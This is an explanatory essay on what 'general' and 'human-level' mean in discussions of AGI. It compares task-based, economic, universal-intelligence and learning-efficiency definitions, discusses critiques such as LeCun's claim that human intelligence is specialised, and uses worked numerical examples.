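# Defining "general" and "human-level" intelligence in AI, and whether more specific names can replace them

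## Where the terms came from and why they are disputed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad rather than specialised ability. Researchers and companies disagree about how broad and how strong that ability must be, and how to measure it. The term "human-level", often used alongside AGI, means matching human performance, but it is incomplete unless the speaker says which humans, on which tasks and under which conditions. Both terms began among small groups of researchers and now appear in company missions, investment plans and government strategies. In September 2026, senior figures at OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived. That month, the science journalist George Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI had met some older definitions of AGI several years before, but still lacked faculties that other definitions treat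 as essential.

### The vocabulary of testing

A model is the program at the core of an AI system. A language model, the most familiar kind, learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next word. A task is work whose result somebody can judge, such as translating a letter or winning a game of chess. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring method, which lets different people test different systems in the same way. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act during a test.

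The harness can greatly change a model's score on the same benchmark. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts the test-taker in unfamiliar interactive environments without written instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra twice. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

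Narrow systems do one kind of thing. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov and could do nothing else without substantial reprogramming. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) adds Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but got a question about Chicago's airports wrong. Engineers would have had to rewrite much of Watson to move it into insurance or call-centre work, which the paper likens to performing brain surgery on a person before each new sort of job. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Ben Goertzel, 2023) offers a similar rule of thumb, that a system is narrow if people have to reprogram it after a small change in the context or the required behaviour.

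Breadth of ability is different from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as Musser notes, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Much of the trouble with "AGI" comes from people confusing breadth with level.

### "Human-level AI" and "strong AI"

The goal of human-level machine intelligence is much older than the acronym AGI. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, traced the first scientific discussion of it to a lecture that Alan Turing gave in 1947. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy wrote that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were the first to start programming computers for general intelligence, in 1954. Their General Problem Solver treated all problem-solving as turning one expression into another by permitted steps, a view McCarthy thought inadequate. In slides from a talk, McCarthy (2004) recalled that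 all the early researchers aimed for human-level intelligence, and that AI as an industrial technology with limited aims came along only in the 1970s. He complained that slow progress had since led many people to redefine AI to leave the hard parts to humans.

McCarthy's own standard was that a human-level program had to cope with open-ended problems, where nobody had settled beforehand which facts were relevant. In his example, a physics examiner asks students how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The expected answer uses the difference in air pressure between top and bottom. A student might instead drop the barometer and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the height. Nobody can list in advance all the everyday knowledge an examiner needs to mark such answers, so a machine that works only from a prepared list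 would fall short of his standard however well it did the physics.

In a 2005 article quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, Nils Nilsson, another early leader of the field, proposed replacing Turing's conversation test with an "employment test", which requires AI programs to be able to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform. In the passage that Adams and colleagues reproduce, he called for a general-purpose system that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special machine for every job. However, a large enough collection of special-purpose programs could pass the test without containing anything that Nilsson would have called educable.

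"Strong AI" originally had a different meaning. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and understands things. He used "weak AI" for the more modest view that computers are useful tools for studying minds. To argue against the strong thesis, Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following English rules for matching Chinese symbols, so well that the written answers look like a native speaker's. The person still understands no Chinese, and Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

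Searle's argument, whether or not it works, does not depend on how broad a program's abilities are. His main target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories, such as one about a man and a burnt hamburger in a restaurant. That program was as narrow as Deep Blue, but one could still make the strong claim about it. High benchmark scores could not settle the matter in Searle's terms either, because the person in the room already gives perfect answers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later used "strong AI" to mean broadly capable machines, with "narrow AI" as its opposite, and "strong AI" has since referred to both a thesis about minds and an engineering goal.

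### How AGI got its name

The physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about future arms races. His definition is more exact than many later ones. It covers systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence, from running a mine to planning a battle. They need not resemble the brain or be conscious. Gubrud cared about replacing people because they had always limited the pace of war production. They tire, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. He doubted that machines would stop at a human level, and expected them to develop through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence".

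The phrase did not catch on at the time. It came up again around 2002, when Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI. Their working title was "Real AI", but they thought it too provocative, since narrow AI is real too. Goertzel asked friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the editors objected to "strong AI" because it implied that everybody else's systems were weak and because it already had Searle's meaning. "General" had the advantage of recalling the g factor, the statistical factor that psychologists use to summarise how people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Goertzel conceded that no real system is totally general and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence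 is, but he liked the name well enough. Nobody pointed out Gubrud's earlier use until some years later.

The preface to *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) gave the name AGI to research "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term". A research programme like this does not need to define what would count as success, and the community that grew up around the name had reasons not to. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel said that many researchers had been hiding their interest in the subject because they feared for their reputations. The first workshop, in Bethesda in 2006, and the yearly conferences from 2008 were meant to be open to every approach, and a demanding definition would have excluded some of those researchers.

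When twelve of these researchers, Adams and colleagues, tried to draw up a roadmap, they judged a fine-grained measure of general intelligence practically impossible and adopted a broad goal in Nilsson's words instead. In 2023 Goertzel listed several related meanings of AGI. One is a system with roughly the sort of intelligence humans have, and another is a system whose intelligence is not tied to a highly specific set of tasks. Others require a system to apply what it has learned in very different contexts, or to interpret a task in the light of the wider world. A system could meet the second definition without meeting the others.

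### From a research banner to a public word

People who were working in AI at the time remember the new name differently. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that it was an attempt to recover the field's original goal after years of work on things like chess programs (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*). Joanna Bryson, who now teaches ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany, saw it as "a pejorative" because it made everyone outside the group look frivolous. She points out that some of the supposedly frivolous work, including work on games, later helped advance machine intelligence.

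Companies then adopted the goal. Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind with Legg and others on a two-step plan, which Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* quotes as "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else." OpenAI wrote AGI into its charter and defined it by economically valuable work.

The meaning of AGI also changed. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry, and according to Mitchell the common definitions dropped the physical world. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. The required level of ability, however, rose. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who say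 "AGI" now mean what he would call superintelligence, or else are asking whether the machine is conscious, which is close to Searle's old question. Broadcasters use the term more loosely. A programme note for KQED's *Tech Writer Kevin Roose on the Trillion-Dollar Sprint* (2026) contrasts AI that finds a recipe with AGI that writes its own recipe, drafts a contract and drives the car, although ordinary chatbots already write recipes and draft contracts.

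### Three disagreements under one word

Some arguments about AGI are only about what the word means. Earlier in 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had been achieved, by which he meant an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that he also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away could agree with Huang about what these agents can and cannot do. No experiment would settle their disagreement, because they would expect the same results.

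Other arguments concern what a given system can do, and evidence helps resolve these. Agüera y Arcas holds that a model which masters language gains access to an open-ended range of other abilities, and researchers can check how far that range extends. But Mitchell warns that a machine that matches a human's score on a bar exam may still be unable to do what that human can. This is because, as Ernest Davis explains in a chapter for the OECD, designers of human tests assume that everyone taking them shares the basic features of human intelligence. Two people may therefore agree on a system's score and still expect different things of it in future, though more tests can narrow their disagreement.

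People also disagree about whether the term AGI is worth having. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", and that AGI is a very good marketing slogan. The best defence of vague words comes from McCarthy, who thought it a waste of time to define an inherently approximate concept precisely. His example was that Hillary and Tenzing certainly climbed Mount Everest, even though nobody can say of every rock whether it belongs to the mountain. The example works because they stood on the summit, which is part of Everest wherever the boundary is drawn. Present AI systems are more like rocks on the lower slopes. They count as AGI under some reasonable definitions and not under others, so calling one AGI without giving the definition leaves out most of the claim.

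In an invented example, a laboratory compares a system with a hundred office workers on ten kinds of office task. The system does better than 90 of the workers on eight of the tasks. It does better than only 30 at picking up a new procedure by watching a colleague, and better than only 10 at keeping track of promises over several weeks. Ana and Bruno both accept these results. Ana says the system is AGI because it outdoes most people at most of the work. Bruno says it is not, because an ordinary colleague does not have gaps like the last two. They would still make the same predictions about what the system would do at work.

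To get past this, Ana and Bruno must first say what type of achievement they mean: doing tasks, learning new ones, replacing paid workers, or having a mind. The sheet mostly records how well tasks were done and has no evidence about having a mind. Next they need a task set, the collection of tasks over which they claim the ability. Minsky's would have included greasing a car. Then they can choose a human baseline. Ana's eight strong results come from comparisons with general office staff, and a comparison with a hundred specialists in each task might reverse them.

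Then they need an aggregation rule, the formula that turns many scores into one. The average across the ten tasks is 76, well above the middle of the group, which supports Ana's view. If they use the lowest score instead, the result is 10, and Bruno is right. Finally, they need to specify the conditions, including how much time and how many attempts the system and the workers had, which tools they had, and which harness was used. If the system had a search engine and a day for each task while the workers had an hour and a pencil, the sheet does not yet compare them on the same work.

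## Finding out which definition a claim rests on

Ana and Bruno first had to settle what kind of achievement they meant by "AGI". Leaving aside Searle's question about minds, the four main candidates are doing what people can do, being able to take over paid work, succeeding in any environment a computer could simulate, and learning new tasks from little experience.

### Doing what people can do

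The most detailed definition based on human tasks is Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, reviewed nine earlier definitions and concluded that a good one should concern what a system can do, so a system needs neither consciousness nor humanlike thinking to qualify. They required what they call metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical work, although they thought a body would make a system more general.

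The scheme rates systems on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard.

| Level | Required performance | Narrow example | General example in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
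| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence |

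From level 2 up, Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. They would judge its English writing, for example, only against people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the levels harder to reach than they look. A Competent AGI has to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, so it would have to be about as good as a middling lawyer, translator and statistician in their respective fields. Nobody can do all that, yet Morris and colleagues match this level with most earlier definitions of AGI.

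A system's rating also depends on what counts as "most" tasks. In September 2023, "Levels of AGI" rated the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, which made them Emerging AGI overall. Models have improved greatly since then, but the table alone isn't enough to rate newer ones, because the paper leaves open which tasks belong on the list, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some are compulsory.

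They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. But they also wrote that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at some level. Suppose a system passes 95 tasks out of 100 but fails five that almost any adult can do. It is an AGI if passing the great majority is enough, but not if a few ordinary failures rule it out.

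The comparison group can also change without anybody noticing. Morris and colleagues define Expert as better than 90% of *skilled* adults, but they gave the image generator DALL-E 2 that rating because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, and most people are not skilled at drawing. They add that DALL-E 2 might be only Competent in practice, because most users cannot write the prompts that bring out its best work.

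The split between narrow and general AI is another difficulty, because generality can be treated as a matter of degree. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AI agents on four graded dimensions: generality, autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity.

A system that handled all of a hospital's paperwork but nothing else would do a far wider range of tasks than Deep Blue and a far narrower range than ChatGPT, so it wouldn't fit well in either column of a two-column table. Degrees of generality would also fit DeepMind's own definition of "general", since a range of tasks can be wider or narrower. A later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), adds a taxonomy of the human mental abilities that an AGI should match. This is a step towards cognitive profiles, which give each ability a separate score.

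### Taking over paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". The company has also used other wordings. Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems" instead of "highly autonomous systems" in *The OpenAI Mission*. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither autonomy nor work.

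These differences can change whether a system counts as AGI. Suppose a system gives better answers than any expert but acts only when asked. It may well be smarter than humans, but it is hardly "highly autonomous". Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from capability, on a scale that runs from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts alone. If designers chose to use a very capable system only as a consultant, its level of AGI would not drop.

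People already measure economic value, which is an advantage of using it in a definition. The same paper objects that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price. It also warns against making deployment part of the definition, because the law might bar a system from a job it is able to do. A claim that AI *could* replace most workers is therefore different from a claim that it has replaced them.

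"Most" also needs a unit, such as jobs or wages. Imagine an economy with 80 clerks who each earn $30,000 and 20 surgeons who each earn $200,000. A system that outperforms all the clerks and none of the surgeons can do 80% of the jobs, but those jobs account for only 37.5% of the wages. Once software does a task cheaply, customers stop paying much for it, so the tasks a system can do may make up a shrinking share of the economy.

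Nilsson's employment test covers a wider range of jobs. His sample jobs, listed on a lecture slide, include convention planner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner. A system that could do every desk job but no housekeeping might satisfy OpenAI's charter, if desk work is most of the economy by value, but it would fail the cleaning part of Nilsson's test. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) treats the employment test as more demanding than requiring a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar house or to earn a degree at a human university.

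Some people use a single money-making feat instead. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn this into $1 million within several months. Huang's claim about a billion-dollar app is of the same type. Such a test is easy to score, but a program that can only trade might pass it.

### Succeeding in every environment

Legg and his colleague Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that did not depend on human jobs, senses or culture. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they started from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and defined each part mathematically.

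In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Always guessing one is the best policy with fair coins, but if the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this pattern, as long as something determines the reward.

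The measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter only admit environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
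- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024.
- Σ means adding up the weighted results over all the environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many.
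- Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights are needed because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. A polynomial can fit these numbers and give 58 next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. An agent that assumes simple patterns will do well, on average, in environments weighted this way.

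A toy version with three environments, of 3, 5 and 10 bits, shows the effect. A specialist gets full reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing in the others, so it scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A modest learner gets 0.6 in the 3-bit environment, 0.4 in the 5-bit one and nothing in the 10-bit one, so it scores 0.6/8 + 0.4/32, or 0.0875, about 90 times as high. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter ranked Deep Blue very low on their scale, below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward. They did not know where humans would rank. Much of the brain is specialised for handling our particular senses, and they thought some learning algorithms might compare well with us. The score that would count as "human-level" on this scale is therefore unknown.

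Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because nobody can calculate K in general. Proving that a program is the shortest one that gives a certain description requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of these may run for a very long time, and there is no general method for telling which will eventually stop with the right output and which will run for ever. Finding a short program gives an upper limit for K, but a shorter one may still exist.

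In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness tried to turn the definition into a practical test. The general method is to run an agent in a large sample of environments and replace K with a measure of complexity that also accounts for running time, which makes it computable. The result is an estimate that depends on the sample and on the substitute for K.

Legg and Hutter did not think this counted against the definition, which they compared to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check for every regularity. If they defined it by a fixed list of tests instead, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. This is a good argument for separating a definition from its tests, but it does not help anyone check a claim. *From AGI to ASI* (2026)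 describes AI progress as an increase in an agent's "hypothetical" Legg-Hutter score, and any evidence of such an increase has to come from other measurements.

The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights depend on the choice of reference computer too. Changing it alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expected to be small for reasonable machines. But each extra bit halves the weight, so a difference of ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

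### Learning from little experience

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that tests of skill measure the wrong thing, because developers can "buy" as much skill as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

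Legg and Hutter would give a high score to an enormous look-up table that contained a good response to every situation in a huge range of environments, and they wrote that they did not care how inefficient it was. Chollet would disagree, because he defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much skill a system gains on new tasks for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. For him, the intelligence would lie in whatever process had filled in the table.

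The *scope* of a claim is the set of tasks it covers and the value one places on each. Chollet thought that no scale made sense without a scope, and that the only workable scope for now was the range of tasks that matter to people.

*Priors* are what the system already has when training starts. To measure them, Chollet takes the shortest program that solves the task well enough and asks how much of it the untrained system supplies. The measure runs from 0, when the system supplies nothing useful, to 1, when it contains the whole solution. Knowledge that is irrelevant to the task hardly counts.

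*Experience* is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, not the number of examples. If a fast learner understands a task after ten lessons, Chollet doesn't count the next 90 as experience, but he counts all 100 for a slow learner that needs them.

*Generalization difficulty* is how far the solution must go beyond what was enough in training. Suppose a system learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". If the next point is −0.1 and the right answer is "true", this rule fails, but a program that stored both points and copied the answer of the nearer one would succeed. If the shortest rule from training also works in the test, generalization difficulty is zero, and the system gets no credit for intelligence however well it does.

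Roughly, each task that a system learns to solve contributes:

value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet averages this over the ways training might go, and then over the tasks in scope. The look-up table scores zero, because it contains the solution from the start and so doesn't need to generalize.

Like Legg and Hutter's measure, Chollet's can't be calculated exactly, because he defines priors, experience and generalization difficulty by the lengths of shortest programs. As a practical alternative, he created a benchmark called ARC, the forerunner of ARC-AGI-3. ARC's puzzles are meant to be new to the test-taker and to need only basic knowledge of things like objects, counting and shapes.

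*What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024) goes further and makes learning a requirement for any intelligence. It defines AGI as a computer system that adapts to an open environment with limited resources. Xu concludes that typical machine-learning systems show intelligence while they train but none when people test them afterwards. Levels of AGI, by contrast, rates the finished system by its test results.

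### Placing the definitions, and three charges against them

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by two questions. The first is whether the system must be able to do tasks straight away or to learn them. The second is which tasks matter: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. The paper, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun co-wrote, then argues that existing definitions are inconsistent, infeasible or impossible to assess.

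| Definition | Do or learn | Range of tasks | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Do, with learning as one of the tasks | What humans can do, except physical work | Infeasible |
| OpenAI's charter | Do | Important things humans can do | Inconsistent, and impossible to assess |
| Nilsson's employment test | Do | Important things humans can do | Inconsistent |
| Legg and Hutter's measure | Do, though the agent must learn on the way | Anything computable | Infeasible |
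| Chollet's measure | Learn | What humans can do | Inconsistent |

The charge of inconsistency depends on the argument that humans are not really general, and that a definition based on human abilities therefore cannot define *general* intelligence. Even if this is right, it is an objection only to the name. OpenAI's charter definition does not contradict itself by covering only valuable work, and Chollet says he means "general" in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they describe the goal of a whole field, because researchers who think humans are general may aim only to imitate humans. That is a reason to choose a better name, but researchers could still use the same test under it.

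The charge of infeasibility relies partly on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which all learning methods perform equally well on average when every possible problem has equal weight. Legg and Hutter had already answered that they do not give every environment equal weight. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy would have almost none to spend on each of infinitely many tasks. But the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula add up to no more than 1, so a finite number of environments accounts for nearly all of the score. Only the maximum score is out of reach, because it belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run. The charge is weaker still against Levels of AGI, which requires success on most human cognitive tasks, not on infinitely many tasks.

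The third charge has more force. Goldfeder and colleagues say that testing OpenAI's definition would take an ever-growing set of benchmarks, and Morris and colleagues likewise accept that their own test would need new tasks all the time. One can get round this by fixing a list of occupations and their wages in a certain year, although the claim is then only about that list. (Goldfeder and colleagues' table of charges contains OpenAI's wording twice, and one entry wrongly credits it to Morris and colleagues, who had merely quoted it.)

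Their own proposal has a similar problem. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how quickly it learns. But they leave "useful" for others to define, and speed alone can mislead, because a system with the solution already built in would seem to learn instantly. Chollet accounts for priors to detect such cases.

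### An example in which the ranking flips

Suppose two systems face the same 100 tasks. System A solves 90 of them after training on a million examples of each, while System B solves 60 after training on ten examples of each.

A wins by 90 to 60 if what matters is doing the tasks, but B looks far better if what matters is learning them. B used 1,000 examples in all and A used 100 million, so B solved over 60,000 times as many tasks per example.

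Chollet's measure does not count examples, however, so a fairer comparison needs his quantities. Let every task have the same value, let skill be 1 for a solved task and 0 for an unsolved one, and let both systems start with priors of 0.1. Suppose generalization difficulty is 0.5 for both, which favors A because a million examples probably leave less to generalize. B's ten examples give it experience of 0.4. A learns slowly and needs the same information many times, so its experience is 2.0. Each task that A solves then contributes 0.5 ÷ 2.1, or about 0.24, and its average over the 100 tasks is 0.21. Each task that B solves contributes 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, and its average is 0.60, almost three times A's.

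Now suppose we learn that B's developers built most of the solutions into it. Its priors are really 0.9, and the ten examples supplied only 0.05, leaving 0.05 to generalize. Each solved task contributes 0.05 ÷ 0.95, and B's average falls to about 0.03. A is ahead again, although neither system's number of solved tasks has changed.

Ranking the systems by paid work could give yet another result. If the ten tasks that A fails account for 55% of the wages, and B solves all ten, B does most of the economically valuable work and A does not. None of these rankings is the true one. An employer with a fixed job and plenty of data should prefer A, and one whose tasks change every week should prefer B, unless B's quick learning came from its developers.

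### Questions that identify the definition

People who say that a system is or is not AGI often do not define the term. Asking what would change their minds usually shows which definition they are using.

- Would the claim still stand if the developers had trained the system on millions of very similar tasks? Someone who says yes cares about what the system can do. Someone who says no is thinking of learning, as Chollet does.
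- Would it still stand if nobody would pay for the work? If not, the definition is an economic one, like OpenAI's, and one should ask whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages.
- Does the system have to be doing the work already, or is it enough that it could?
- Would it matter if the system could not clean a room? It would to Nilsson, but not to Morris and colleagues.
- Does the system have to act on its own, or may it wait for instructions?
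- Would success at tasks that mean nothing to people count? Only a definition like Legg and Hutter's gives much credit for this, and the speaker then needs to say which computable substitute produced the score.
- How many ordinary failures would it take to defeat the claim? If the answer is one, the speaker wants a system without gaps. If it is more than half the list, the speaker only wants one that is good at most things.

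## Deciding whether any intelligence is literally general

Goldfeder and colleagues called most definitions of AGI inconsistent because, in their view, humans are not really general. Yann LeCun, a co-author, had publicly defended that view in December 2025, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had told him he was wrong.

### What LeCun and Hassabis disagreed about

According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on The Information Bottleneck podcast (*EP20*, 2025) that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes an earlier interview in which he said it seems general because we cannot imagine tasks outside our comprehension, so we judge ourselves only on the ones we can imagine. LeCun did not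 object to the term "human-level", and was willing to speak of rat-level and cat-level intelligence too. In a talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he proposed replacing "AGI" with "Advanced Machine Intelligence".

LeCun's main example was chess. A player who looks ahead has to consider each possible move, each reply to it, and so on. With 30 possible moves at every turn, there are over 24 million sequences after five turns. People do not have the memory to search so many, so in his words "we suck at it". Goldfeder and colleagues make the same point about Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player of all time. Carlsen is very good compared with other people, but a programmer can now write a program that plays much better without great difficulty.

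Hassabis replied on the social network X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, but said the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both the human brain and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. On chess, he found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

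The chess example is weaker than it looks because it concerns how strong an ability is, while generality concerns the range of abilities. Hassabis's reply about inventing chess does address range, but it also proves less than he suggests. Large teams of engineers designed the 747 using centuries of written knowledge, so the aircraft is better evidence of a civilisation's abilities than of a single brain's.

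### What a Turing machine can and cannot learn

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following fixed rules. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program that any computer can run. A person with enough paper and patience could also carry out any program by hand, and in this sense a brain approximates a universal machine.

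However, running a program is much easier than discovering it. A laptop with enough memory can run any program too, and nobody calls the laptop generally intelligent. Hassabis's claim is about learning, and taken literally it is false even with unlimited time and memory. Suppose a program predicts each next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones. A second program can generate a sequence by running this predictor on the digits so far and always choosing the opposite of its prediction. The predictor will then be wrong every time. This works against any predictor, so no single program can learn everything computable. If brains are Turing machines, they have the same limit.

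This limit would bother few people, because they seldom need to predict a sequence designed to defeat them. Goldfeder and colleagues point to a more practical limit. They doubt that brains are approximately universal, but argue that even if brains are, people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, suppose a rule gives a yes-or-no answer for each combination of 32 yes-or-no facts. If the rule has no pattern, a person can learn it only by seeing all of the roughly 4.3 billion combinations, which would take 136 years at one a second. Yampolskiy suggests showing that a task is beyond people by estimating how long they would need and comparing that with a very long life of 120 years.

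A machine would also have to see all 4.3 billion cases, though it could get through them faster. Showing that *human* learning is specialised requires tasks that have a pattern people cannot find.

LeCun's best example, which Yampolskiy quotes, is a thought experiment of this kind. A surgeon cuts an infant's optic nerve and inserts a device that shuffles its million or so fibres, always in the same way. All the information still reaches the brain, but the wiring of the visual system suits signals in which neighbouring fibres carry neighbouring parts of the picture. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Yampolskiy also gives real examples, such as AI systems that can predict people's age, sex and smoking status from images of the back of the eye. Chollet adds that people are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but they are worse at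 finding the longest route than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point next.

Yampolskiy defines a general agent as one that can learn anything that any other agent can learn, and concludes that humans are not general intelligences. He imagines a company that announces a human-level AI. A customer finds that it cannot multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number, and the company replies that most people can't either. The example is a good warning against treating "general" and "human-level" as synonyms. But his definition makes AGI the same thing as superintelligence, and he draws conclusions "from definitions" about how suddenly AI will overtake us, which a definition cannot settle. His list of tasks that are impossible for humans also covers only what people cannot do without computers. One of the tasks is reading eye images, and people wrote the programs that do it, so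 whether the task is beyond us depends on whether tools count.

LeCun is right that no finite intelligence is literally general, since none is good at everything or able to learn everything. Hassabis comes close to granting this when he says that finite systems have to specialise. They still disagree about whether "general" is a fair word for something very broad but limited. Ordinary English allows this use, since a general hospital does not treat every disease. One could accept or reject LeCun's forecast that language models will not lead to AGI whichever way one uses the word.

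### The No Free Lunch theorem

Hassabis was referring to the No Free Lunch theorem when he conceded that finite systems must specialise. Goldfeder and colleagues use the same theorem to argue for specialised AI. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997. It is about search methods, which try possible solutions one after another, looking for one that scores well.

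Let *f* be a problem, meaning a function that gives a score to each of a finite number of possible solutions. Let *a* and *b* be any two search methods that never try the same solution twice, and let *d* be a list of scores that a method might have found after *m* tries. Then

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where each sum runs over every possible *f*. In other words, if all possible problems count equally, any given list of scores is as likely to come from one method as from the other. A clever method does no better than a blind one. A companion theorem covers learning: if all possible rules count equally, every learning method is right equally often about cases it has not seen.

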